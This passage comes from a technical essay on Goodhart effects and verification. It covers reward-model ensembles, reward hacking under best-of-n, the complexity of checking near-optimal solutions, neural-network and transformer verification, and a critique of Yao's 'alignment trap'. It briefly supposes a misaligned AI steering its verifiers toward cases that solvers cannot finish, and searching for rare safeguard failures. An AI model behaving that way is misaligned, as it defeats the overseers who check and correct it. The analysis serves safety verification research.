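$$J_T(\hat\pi)\ge L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,$$

so regret is at most $J_T(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$. $L(\hat\pi)$ is also a guaranteed minimum for the target, which is what many specifications ask for.

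It is hard to find a valid $L$ for a neural network. Developers often train an ensemble of reward models instead and use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a margin for disagreement. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Suppose each of five models overrates any given bad response with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it with probability 1 in 100,000. But a single such response can make best-of-$n$ fail, and a search that samples 100,000 different bad responses has a 63% chance of finding one. If half of each model's overrating comes from a cause that all five share, the lowest of the five scores is too high for at least 5% of bad responses, and a search that samples 14 bad responses has a better-than-even chance of finding one that all five overrate.

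The models are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same data. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, only one comparison provided evidence about length, and the annotator got it wrong 27% of the time. When that happened, models trained on the data from different random starts would all reach the same wrong conclusion, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Training each model on a resampled copy of the data would create some disagreement, since about 37% of copies would omit the comparison, but no copy would contain evidence that long responses are worse.

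Experiments with ensembles suggest the same. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. When Liu and colleagues trained a chatbot against that kind of ensemble, it improved only slightly on the reference policy. Its worst-case return was also lower than with their own method, though their method is designed to optimise worst-case return.

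### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimising a proxy starts to do harm. Their argument relies on theorems about extremely strong optimisation. If the proxy's error has a thinner tail than the target, optimisation stays useful, but if the error has a heavier tail, optimisation can become useless or harmful. For a general-purpose AI system, nobody can write the target down as a formula or, therefore, know how heavy the error's tail is. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation firmly, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model.

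The methods above give limits in advance, but each replaces the unknown turning point with another number that must be checked (an angle, an error scale or a correlation). A correlation is often easier to check than the turning point because it concerns only the reference policy's ordinary behaviour. If people can judge the target, about 1,000 judged responses would usually be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.8 to within a few hundredths.

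Rare errors are harder to detect. In the version of the one-in-10,000 example with ordinary responses worth 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.995. A test on 1,000 responses will probably contain no worthless ones, and the estimate will then be exactly 1. At $r=1$ the penalty disappears, and a policy that gives only worthless responses appears to meet the theorem's condition. With the correct correlation, that policy would need a proxy gain of 10 standard deviations to meet it, and its gain is only 5. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one worthless response, the developers would have to judge about 30,000 responses.

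The developers can still get a valid guarantee from the smaller test if they allow for what it might have missed. Finding no overrated responses among 1,000 shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of responses are overrated. Best-of-10 can't make any response more than ten times as likely, so at most 3% of the responses it selects are overrated. If no error exceeds 1, the average overrating is at most 0.03. The test doesn't locate the turning point, but the developers don't need to know where it is for this guarantee to hold. For best-of-100, they would need about 10,000 judgements for the same guarantee.

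Developers who can measure the target during optimisation can also look for the turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average target value has at most one turning point as best-of-$n$ draws more samples. If the value has risen and then started to fall, more samples won't bring it back up, but a fall from the start may still reverse. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version, which chooses randomly among the $n$ samples but favours those with high proxy scores. It finds that when the proxy has errors, each $n$ has a best strength of preference. This strength depends on the size of the proxy's error, so developers would again have to compare the proxy with the target.

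Maier and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for tasks where people can judge samples reliably. It is much more convincing for tasks where they can't, such as writing plans whose consequences nobody can assess. But for those tasks, Maier and colleagues' advice to stop early has no guarantee either, because nobody can tell how large the safety margin should be. In the example with options a, b and c, the target starts to fall as soon as optimisation begins, so the only sufficient margin would have been not to optimise at all.

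## How hard is it to check every near-optimal solution?

Each guarantee in the previous section depends on a number that somebody has to estimate, such as an error scale or a correlation. Designers who can write the specification as a computer program can instead check directly whether every near-optimal solution meets it. This requires no assumptions about the proxy's errors, but there are usually far too many solutions to test one at a time. For example, there are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

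A better method might get the answer without listing the solutions. To find out whether one exists, we need an exact statement of the problem. The input consists of:

- a fast program that computes the proxy score $P(x)$ of any $n$-bit solution $x$
- a fast program $S$ that returns pass or fail for any solution
- a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

We want to decide whether $S(x)$ is a pass for every $x$ with $P(x)\ge P^*-\varepsilon$. We can assume that scores are whole numbers of limited length, since a score of 0.98 can be written as 98 hundredths. We also make the designers' task easier by assuming that a program can check the specification.

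### Four classes of problems

The class P (unrelated to the proxy $P$) contains the yes-or-no problems that some program always solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true. Anyone who finds such an assignment can prove the answer is "yes" by substituting the values into the formula.

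coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. For example, "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment proves the answer is "no".

P with an NP oracle contains the problems that a fast program could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. The program can choose each question based on earlier answers.

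A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that P differs from the other three classes, but researchers widely suspect that the hardest problems in those three take exponential time (Eisner, 2000, *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*).

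### When the best score is known

If $P^*$ is given, a "no" answer has a short proof, namely one solution that scores at least $P^*-\varepsilon$ and fails the specification. We can check the proof by running the two programs on that solution, so the problem is in coNP.

Checking that every near-optimal solution meets the specification is also coNP-complete. Given any formula with $n$ variables, we can give every solution a proxy score of 0 and say that $x$ meets the specification if the formula is false when its variables are set to the bits of $x$. Every solution is then near-optimal, and they all meet the specification if and only if no assignment makes the formula true. A fast way to do this check would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

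No choice of the tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the problem easy in general, because when the proxy is constant, the near-optimal set contains every solution even at $\varepsilon=0$. Large ties also occur in practice. If the proxy is the number of tests that a program passes, all the programs that pass every test have the same score, and the designers have to check whether each of them meets the specification.

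It is much easier to prove that the check fails than that it passes. One bad near-optimal solution proves that it fails, but unless NP = coNP, some cases that pass have no short proof.

### When the best score has to be found

$P^*$ is usually unknown, but binary search with an oracle can find it. If scores run from 0 to 1,023, the first question is whether any solution scores at least 512. The next threshold is 768 if the answer is yes and 256 if it is no. Ten questions determine $P^*$, and an eleventh asks whether any solution within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$ fails the specification. Scores of up to about a million require only 21 questions, so the problem is in P with an NP oracle.

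We can also use the same method to find the highest score, $F$, of any solution that fails. The specification then holds for every tolerance below $P^*-F$. In the three-option example, this limit is 0.02 if the optimiser has to return one option outright. Besançon and colleagues define a similar quantity for bilevel problems, the radius of near-optimal feasibility. It is the most the follower can fall short of its optimum while the leader still has a workable decision. In their worked example, the leader has to choose $x\ge5\varepsilon$, so if $x$ couldn't exceed 2, the radius would be 0.4.

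We can show that the problem is complete for P with an NP oracle by using a result from Krentel's *The Complexity of Optimization Problems* (1988). Each satisfying assignment of a formula can be read as a binary number, with true as 1 and false as 0. Krentel's problem is to decide whether the largest such number ends in 1. We use the version in Sugishita and Carvalho's *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026), where the answer is "no" if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

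The translation gives each assignment that satisfies the formula its own binary value as its proxy score, and gives every other assignment $-1$. The specification requires an assignment to satisfy the formula and end in 1, and the tolerance is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the near-optimal set contains only its largest satisfying assignment, so the check solves Krentel's problem. If it isn't satisfiable, every assignment ties at $-1$ and fails the specification. For example, if a formula with three variables requires only that the first and third are not both true, its largest satisfying assignment is 110, which scores 6 and ends in 0, so the check returns "no".

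*Unary negation* (2013) explains the idea behind the proof that Krentel's problem is so hard. Suppose a program asks an oracle a series of questions. We can write a formula with one variable for each answer, which allows 1 (yes) only with a valid proof but allows 0 (no) without one. A satisfying assignment may therefore contain a false "no" but never a false "yes". The largest satisfying assignment sets the first answer to 1 if possible, then the second, and so on, so all its answers are correct. Its last bit can record the program's final output.

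The same arguments classify the other two claims that people might make about an optimised proxy:

| Claim | Best score known | Best score unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The returned solution passes | in P | in P |
| Some near-optimal solution passes | NP-complete | complete for P with an NP oracle |
| Every near-optimal solution passes | coNP-complete | complete for P with an NP oracle |

Designers can avoid searching for $P^*$ by checking every solution that scores at least $P(\hat x)-\varepsilon$, where $\hat x$ is the solution the optimiser returned. This covers the whole near-optimal set, because $P(\hat x)$ can't exceed $P^*$, and it puts the problem back in coNP. But the check becomes stricter when the optimiser does badly. If the optimiser had returned c in the three-option example, the check would also cover b and fail, although the only optimal solution is a.

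### Choosing the proxy as well

So far the proxy has been fixed, but designers may instead have a family of proxies, such as all the ways of setting the weights in a reward function, and want to know whether any of them passes. They can check ten candidates in turn. But 50 yes-or-no settings give about $10^{15}$ candidates, which is too many to check that way, so having to find one that passes adds to the difficulty of checking a single proxy.

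Let $\theta$ stand for the settings. A proxy passes if there are settings $\theta$ and a solution $x^*$ such that, for every solution $x$,

$$P_\theta(x)\le P_\theta(x^*)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(S(x)\text{ passes or }P_\theta(x)<P_\theta(x^*)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first condition makes $x^*$ the best solution for that proxy, and the second is the check. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ consists of problems of this form, which ask whether there is a choice such that a quickly checkable condition holds for every response. It contains P with an NP oracle and is probably larger.

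This problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. We can split each solution into two parts, $u$ and $w$, and have the family contain one proxy for each possible $u$, which scores 1 for solutions that begin with that $u$ and 0 for all others. At zero tolerance, some proxy passes if and only if there is a $u$ for which $S(u,w)$ passes for every $w$. Deciding whether such a $u$ exists is a standard $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem when $S$ can be any formula.

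Eisner found nearly the same sequence of classes in linguistics. In Optimality Theory, a grammar ranks a set of constraints, and the grammatical form of a word is the one that best satisfies the ranked constraints. Checking that a given ranking makes fully observed forms optimal is coNP-complete. If the learner heard only part of each form, checking whether some optimal form matches that part is complete for P with an NP oracle. Deciding whether any ranking fits such partial observations is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

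The designers' problem is also a bilevel problem, with the designers as the leader and the optimiser as the follower. Besançon and colleagues prove that guarding against near-optimal responses generally leaves such a problem in the same complexity class. A program that checks a leader's decision already needs an oracle to confirm that the follower's response is optimal, and it can use the same oracle to find the most damaging near-optimal response. This works if adding a linear constraint and changing the objective leaves the follower's problem in its complexity class.

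Linear problems are easier. Sugishita and Carvalho consider the case in which the leader and the follower both have linear objectives and constraints, and the leader's decision shifts the follower's constraints. It is then NP-complete to decide whether the leader has a decision for which some optimal response meets the leader's requirements. Besançon and colleagues show that the stricter version, in which every near-optimal response must meet the requirements, is in NP if the follower's problem is linear and the requirements are linear in the response. They also show that if the requirements are convex but not linear, the adversary has to maximise a convex function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general.

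Designers who are unsure of the target face a related problem. Suppose they know each item's cost only to within an interval, and they want the solution with the smallest worst-case regret. A given solution's regret is largest when every item it uses is at the top of its interval and every other item is at the bottom. Calculating that regret means solving the original problem once with those costs. Searching for the solution that minimises it adds the second layer of optimisation.

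Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, prove that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for a broad class of original problems, including knapsack and the travelling salesman problem. More than 50 of these classifications are new. Earlier proofs handled one problem at a time, because the usual translations between problems preserve whether a solution exists but not which solutions are optimal. Grüne and colleagues use translations that match the optimal solutions of the two problems item by item. Their result implies that none of these regret problems can be written compactly as an integer linear programme, the form that standard optimisation software accepts, unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are the same class.

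### Similar scores, different solutions

Solutions with nearly the same score can differ substantially, so the designers can't rely on inspecting the best one to infer what the other near-optimal solutions are like.

Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 10 kilograms and is worth 1,000. Ten others each weigh 1 kilogram and are worth 99.9. The best load is the heavy item, worth 1,000, and the next best is all ten light items, worth 999. The two loads share no items, and no feasible load mixes heavy and light items because the heavy one fills the knapsack. With a tolerance of 1, the near-optimal set consists of these two loads. If one of the light items is flammable and the specification forbids flammable goods, inspecting the best load would not reveal the problem.

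Similar solutions can also have very different scores. Removing the heavy item from the best load changes only one of the eleven decisions about what to pack, but reduces the value from 1,000 to 0. *Approximating Solution Structure* (van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues, 2007) makes the general point that a method can get close to the best value without getting close to the best solution, and vice versa. The paper proposes measuring closeness to the best solution separately, for example by counting the bits in which two solutions differ.

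Getting even slightly close in this sense can be as hard as solving the problem exactly. *The intrinsic hardness of structure approximation* (Nizamee, 2014) surveys such results, including one about satisfiability that has a simple proof. Suppose a fast algorithm always matched some satisfying assignment on at least 51% of the bits. To solve a formula with 100 variables, we can add 9,900 copies of the first variable, with clauses that force every copy to equal it. The algorithm then gets at least 5,100 of the 10,000 bits right. At most 100 of these are original variables, so at least 5,000 of the 9,900 copies are right. This is more than half, so the value that most copies take is correct for the first variable. Fixing that value and repeating the process for the other variables gives a complete satisfying assignment.

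For some proxies, all near-optimal solutions are similar. Suppose a proxy has a single sharp peak, and any solution at distance $d$ from the best one scores at least $d^2$ less. With a tolerance of 0.01, every near-optimal solution is then within 0.1 of the best. Besançon and colleagues show that if a constraint holds at a solution with a margin of $m$, and its value changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it also holds everywhere within a distance of $m/K$. If $m=0.3$ at the best solution and $K=2$, this distance is 0.15, so all the near-optimal solutions meet the constraint. The knapsack example has no such guarantee because it has two separate peaks of almost the same height.

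### Easy to optimise, hard to check

The check can be hard even if the proxy is trivial to optimise. Suppose an assistant can complete or skip each of three tasks, and both the proxy and the target add up the value of the completed tasks.

| Task | Proxy value | Target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The best solution is to complete every task, which gives a proxy score of 9 and a target value of 12. With a tolerance of 4, the assistant may skip any tasks whose proxy values add up to at most 4. The worst choice is to skip task 3, which lowers the target value to 7.

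Finding the worst choice is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The tolerance is the weight limit, the proxy values are the weights, and the adversary maximises the lost target value. Besançon and colleagues give a general reason for such cases, which is that adding a linear constraint can destroy the special structure that makes the best solution to some problems easy to find. The requirement that the proxy score be within $\varepsilon$ of the best is such a constraint.

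However, knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems. With 60 tasks there are about $10^{18}$ combinations, but a program doesn't have to try them all if proxy values are whole numbers and the tolerance is 1,000. It can take the tasks one at a time and record the largest possible target loss for each total proxy loss from 0 to 1,000, which takes about 60,000 table entries. The method becomes slow only when the tolerance is very large.

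Even then, rounding gives a useful answer. Nizamee describes a knapsack algorithm that rounds the items' values and always finds a load worth at least a chosen fraction of the best. Suppose designers set this fraction to 99% and the algorithm finds a near-optimal solution that loses 4.95 units of target value. No near-optimal solution can then lose more than $4.95/0.99=5$ units. This gives the designers a proven limit, although they haven't found the exact worst case.

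### When a linear programme is enough

The check becomes easy in a finite decision process if the designers know all the rewards and transition probabilities and allow policies to randomise. Both returns are then linear in the occupancy measure $\mu$ (the discounted frequency of each action in each state). The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative numbers that satisfy one equation for each state $s'$:

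$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}q(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

Here $d_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $q(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The equation requires the time spent in a state to come from starting there or from arriving from any state, including itself. Any solution corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

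A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. The check takes two of them:

1. Maximise the proxy return $\sum\mu(s,a)P(s,a)$ over all occupancy measures. The result is $P^*$.
2. Minimise the target return $\sum\mu(s,a)T(s,a)$ over the occupancy measures whose proxy return is at least $P^*-\varepsilon$.

The second result is the worst target value of any near-optimal policy. If it meets the required minimum, so does every near-optimal policy. A process with 1,000 states and 10 actions gives 10,000 unknowns and about 1,000 equations, which is a routine size.

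In the example with options a, b and c, there is only one state, and the unknowns are the probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. To do the most damage, the adversary solves

$$\text{maximise }0.80\,p_b+0.10\,p_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad0.02\,p_b+0.40\,p_c\le\varepsilon,$$

where the first sum is the target value lost, the second is the proxy score lost, and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution is $p_b=50\varepsilon$ and $p_c=0$, until $p_b$ reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=0.02$. This confirms the earlier result that the worst target value is $0.90-40\varepsilon$, so the specification of 0.60 holds for tolerances up to 0.0075.

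Linear programmes also come with short proofs of their answers. Here the proof is the number 40, because each of the three options satisfies

$$T\ge0.90-40\,(1.00-P).$$

For a and b the two sides are equal, and for c the right-hand side is $-15.10$. Because the inequality holds for every option, it also holds for averages over them, so any mixture with an expected proxy score of at least $1.00-\varepsilon$ has an expected target value of at least $0.90-40\varepsilon$. Anyone can verify this without trusting the software that found the multiplier 40. With many states, the proof contains a single such multiplier, plus one number for each state.

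The multiplier also turns the adversary's task into ordinary planning. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the adversary looks for a policy that maximises $\lambda P-T$, a reward that favours behaviour scoring well on the proxy and badly on the target. At $\lambda=40$, options a and b both have a combined reward of 39.1, and the worst policy is a mixture of the two. Designers could train an agent on this reward even when the process is too large for a linear programme. Finding a near-optimal policy with a low target value would refute the guarantee, but failing to find one would not prove that the guarantee holds.

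Some specifications are too strict to be useful because policies can randomise. "Never choose option b" fails at every positive tolerance, since a policy can choose b with a tiny probability and remain near-optimal. "Never enter this state" fails for the same reason whenever some policy can reach the state. Designers have to limit the probability instead. The same kind of programme finds the highest probability that a near-optimal policy can reach, which is 5% for option b at a tolerance of 0.001.

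If the system will never randomise, the linear programme still gives a safe answer, because it covers all the deterministic policies as well as the mixtures. In the example with three tasks, a randomising assistant could always skip task 1 and skip task 2 two-thirds of the time. This uses up the tolerance of 4 and lowers the expected target value to about 6.33, compared with 7 for the worst deterministic choice. Both values meet a required minimum of 6. With a minimum of 6.5, the linear programme's check fails even though every deterministic policy within the tolerance meets the minimum, and showing that they do requires solving the knapsack problem.

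### Compact descriptions and partial observation

The linear programme has one unknown for each pair of state and action, so it is fast only when there are few enough states to list. Its solution time is polynomial in the number of states, but engineers usually describe large systems by their variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that description. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, and with 10 actions the programme has about 10 billion unknowns.

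Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this check for all compact descriptions. Suppose an agent chooses $n$ bits in sequence, its state is the list of bits chosen so far, and short programs compute the final proxy and target rewards. This process encodes the original problem about $n$-bit solutions. If the proxy is constant and the target is 1 when a formula is false and 0 when it is true, every policy has an expected target value of 1 only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The check is therefore coNP-hard, even though policies can randomise.

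Partial observation makes the check harder even when there are few states. If two states look the same to an agent without memory, it has to use the same action probabilities in both, and this constraint isn't linear in the occupancy measure. For example, suppose the agent has to turn left in one room and right in the next, and the rooms look identical. If it turns left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The linear programme leaves out the constraint and gives a success probability of 1.

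A small game shows that this makes the check hard. The environment picks a clause at random from a formula of 1,000 clauses, each with three different variables. It shows the agent the names of those variables one at a time, and the agent answers true or false to each. The agent wins if its answers make the clause true. The process has only a few thousand states, and an agent that could see the full state would know the clause and always win. An agent that has no memory and sees only the current name must treat a variable the same way in every clause, so it can win every time only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

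Now suppose the proxy is constant and the specification is that the agent loses at least once in 1,000 games on average. Every policy meets this specification if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so the check is coNP-hard. Random answers don't help the agent, since it can replace each one with a fixed answer that does at least as well. Memory would let the agent respond differently to the same name in different contexts, but the number of histories then grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ histories.

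### Hard problems and typical cases

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They imply that, unless P equals NP, no method for the general check is always fast, always correct and always able to reach an answer. A method can still succeed on most of the cases people care about. Eisner notes that the hardness of learning a grammar doesn't rule out algorithms that do well on average, on small inputs, on real data or for one particular set of constraints. Nizamee adds that practical instances of hard problems sometimes have enough structure for heuristics to work reasonably well.

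The proofs allow arbitrary formulas, but a designer's proxy comes from a particular application and may be easier to check. For example, it may have a single peak, or it may depend on only 20 bits, so that a computer can test all million or so solutions. Designers can also accept a method that sometimes returns "don't know", as long as its other answers are reliable.

A solver that usually performs well can still fail to finish on a particular case. If it runs for a week without finding a bad near-optimal solution or completing its search, the designers have a test result but no guarantee that no such solution exists. They also can't assume that their case is typical if the system under examination helped to produce it, since an adversarial system could steer them towards a case on which the solver gets stuck. How often solvers finish depends on the kind of system, and neural networks have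 been difficult for them.

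## How hard is the check when the system is a neural network?

The previous section assumed that a fast program can tell whether a given solution meets the specification. No such program is known for a trained neural network when the specification must hold for every input. So it is hard to check even one network, let alone the others that training might have returned.

### On and off

Most hardness results concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$. A unit is on if $z$ is positive and off otherwise. For a given pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its input, so a linear programme can check whether any input with that pattern breaks a linear condition, such as "the output is at least 0.5 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1". But each unit can double the number of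 patterns, so 100 units allow up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, patterns.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input breaks a linear condition is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a pattern that contains such an input serves as a short proof. To see why it is hard, we can turn any true-or-false formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes the unit

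$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big),$$

which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false, provided the inputs are all 0 or 1. To discourage fractions, we add the term $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ for each variable, which equals the distance from $a$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms.

A satisfying assignment gives an output of 0. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the output is at least 1 for every input, because rounding the inputs always leaves at least one clause false. That clause's unit outputs at least 1 minus the total distance its three variables moved in rounding, and the other terms add that distance back. A verifier that could always find the smallest output to within 0.4 could therefore decide whether any given formula is satisfiable.

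Proving that no input breaks the condition is coNP-complete, like the check on near-optimal solutions, so checking the network that the optimiser returned is no longer in P unless P equals NP. Checking that every near-optimal network meets the condition is still in coNP if the best proxy score is known, because a counterexample needs only one such network and one input on which it fails.

A network with few inputs can have far fewer patterns of on and off units than the worst case. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 units, each unit switches on or off across a straight line. Thirty-two lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact check takes at most 529 small linear programmes, compared with about four billion if every pattern were possible.

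### How verifiers avoid listing the patterns

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Take the network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le1,$$

and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.2. Each unit outputs at most 1, so simple interval bounds give a limit of 2 and the check is inconclusive. Intervals ignore the fact that the two units are never on together.

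Linear bounds preserve each unit's dependence on the input. On this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le(z+1)/2$, so the sum is at most $(x+1)/2+(1-x)/2=1$, which proves the property. Splitting the input range at zero and using interval bounds also proves it, because one unit is off in each half.

Bound propagation is fast and never approves a network that violates the condition, but it may be inconclusive. Complete solvers also split the problem into smaller and smaller parts until they have proved the condition in every part or found a counterexample. They always finish given enough time, but the number of parts can double with every split.

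In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools that competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The time limits for each benchmark added up to at most six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT came second with techniques from satisfiability solvers, and PyRAT came third. (A seventh competition was due in July 2026, according to Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026).)

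The benchmarks include networks of very different sizes. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million parameters. We can't judge the difficulty of a check from these sizes without knowing the range of inputs it covers, and a network can be in a benchmark without any tool having verified it. Tools typically check whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. A proof of this covers only that image and slight variations of it.

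### Checking the regret of a learned optimiser

Some networks learn to solve optimisation problems, and verifying them means bounding their regret. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that use the electricity demand on a grid to calculate how much each generator should produce. An additional layer keeps each generator within its limits and makes total supply match demand. Regret here is how much more the network's solution costs than the best one.

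If $c(x,y)$ is the cost of decision $y$ for input $x$, the worst case is

$$\max_x\Big[c(x,f(x))-\min_y c(x,y)\Big]=\max_{x,\,y}\Big[c(x,f(x))-c(x,y)\Big],$$

where $y$ ranges over all feasible decisions. The left-hand side is a bilevel problem, but the inner problem disappears, because whoever looks for the largest loss also wants the cheapest alternative. Chen and colleagues gave the right-hand side to a standard solver with a limit of six hours.

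The table shows how long the solver took. For power grids, the percentage is how far overall demand can vary, and local demand can vary by another 5%. A bus is a connection point in the grid. For knapsack problems, the percentage is how far the capacity and item values can vary.

| Problem | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 57 buses | 0.6 s | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Grid, 118 buses | 2.1 s | 12.1 s | 59.4 s |
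| Grid, 300 buses | 166 s | 10,508 s | unfinished |
| Grid, 1,354 buses | unfinished | unfinished | unfinished |
| Knapsack, 10 items | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Knapsack, 50 items | 89 s | 117 s | unfinished |
| Knapsack, 80 items | 1,928 s | 5,998 s | unfinished |

After simplification, the 300-bus problem had 325 yes-or-no variables and the 1,354-bus problem had 1,353. The solver took 63 times as long on the 300-bus grid when the variation in demand rose from 1% to 5%, although the network was the same size.

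An unfinished run still gives a valid upper limit on the loss, but the limit may be too high to be useful. For the largest grid with the widest range of demand, the solver proved the extra cost was at most about \$236 million, while the largest extra cost any search found was about \$0.58 million.

Chen and colleagues also searched for bad inputs by following the gradient of the loss. On the 300-bus grid with 1% variation, this took seven seconds and came within 0.4% of the true worst case. With 5% variation, it found a loss of \$572,000, while the true worst case was \$651,000. With 10% variation, the worst case must be at least \$651,000, because the wider range contains the narrower one, but the best example the solver found in six hours was \$597,000.

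### Inputs of any length

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reads a string of symbols and combines information from different positions using an operation called attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified version with unique hard attention, in which each attention operation reads only the position with the highest score. These transformers accept or reject strings. If accepting a string stands for forbidden behaviour, verifying a transformer means showing that it accepts no string.

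Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings. EXPSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the input. It is provably larger than P, so neither problem can be solved in polynomial time. Unlike the result about ReLU networks, this doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP.

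The problem is so hard because a small transformer can check a very long string. In the proof, the string records a computer's memory, with a binary address next to the contents of each cell. The transformer uses attention to look up matching addresses and check that the contents fit together. With $N$-bit addresses there are $2^N$ cells, and the computation can run for about $2^{2^N}$ steps, which is about $10^{308}$ for $N=10$. The shortest string that the transformer accepts can therefore be extremely long.

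No deployed model reads strings of that length. If input is limited to 1,000 symbols, a forbidden string is short enough to serve as a proof, and the check is in coNP again. It is still impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols gives $10^{5000}$ strings of 1,000 symbols. Deployed language models also use soft attention, which averages over many positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends hard attention as a stepping stone, partly because trained transformers often concentrate on very few positions.

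Systems that can run any program are subject to Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour (one that some programs have and others lack). To see why, suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program is harmless. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program is harmless exactly when $M$ never finishes, so the procedure could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

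Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a model of fixed size. With a limited context and limited numerical precision, the model has finitely many possible inputs. Running it on all of them would in principle give the answer, but not in any realistic amount of time. The theorem becomes relevant again for an idealised agent that can write and run programs with unlimited memory.

### Yao's alignment trap

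Two preprints use results like these to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification becomes infeasible when it matters most. More capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer errors, but the work needed to verify a very low error rate grows exponentially.

Yao proves that verification is hard by using a system that acts unsafely exactly when a formula with $m$ variables is false. If the formula is always true, the system's error rate is zero. Otherwise it is at least $2^{-m}$, because at least one of the $2^m$ inputs causes an error. Checking whether the error rate is below some threshold smaller than $2^{-m}$ would therefore determine whether the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

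The proof works only for thresholds below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits. That is about one in a million for 20 bits, but about $10^{-301}$ for 1,000 bits. Yao claims that checking for less than one error in a million is coNP-complete, and that a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ is in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ only when $m$ is below 30, so it leaves out the more complex systems. Deciding exactly which side of $10^{-9}$ the error rate is on could still be hard, since it may require counting the errors. But random tests can estimate the rate, and the number of tests needed doesn't depend on $m$.

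In reply to a related objection, Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare cases where safeguards fail, so good average behaviour gives little assurance. This is a good reason to require no errors at all, and the hardness proof holds for that requirement.

Yao's claims about the rarity of safe systems have weaker support. One theorem bounds the fraction of possible behaviours that are safe at $2^{-2^m}$, but it assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. The bound also doesn't show how hard it is to build a safe system, since correct sorting programs are extremely rare among random programs and people write them routinely.

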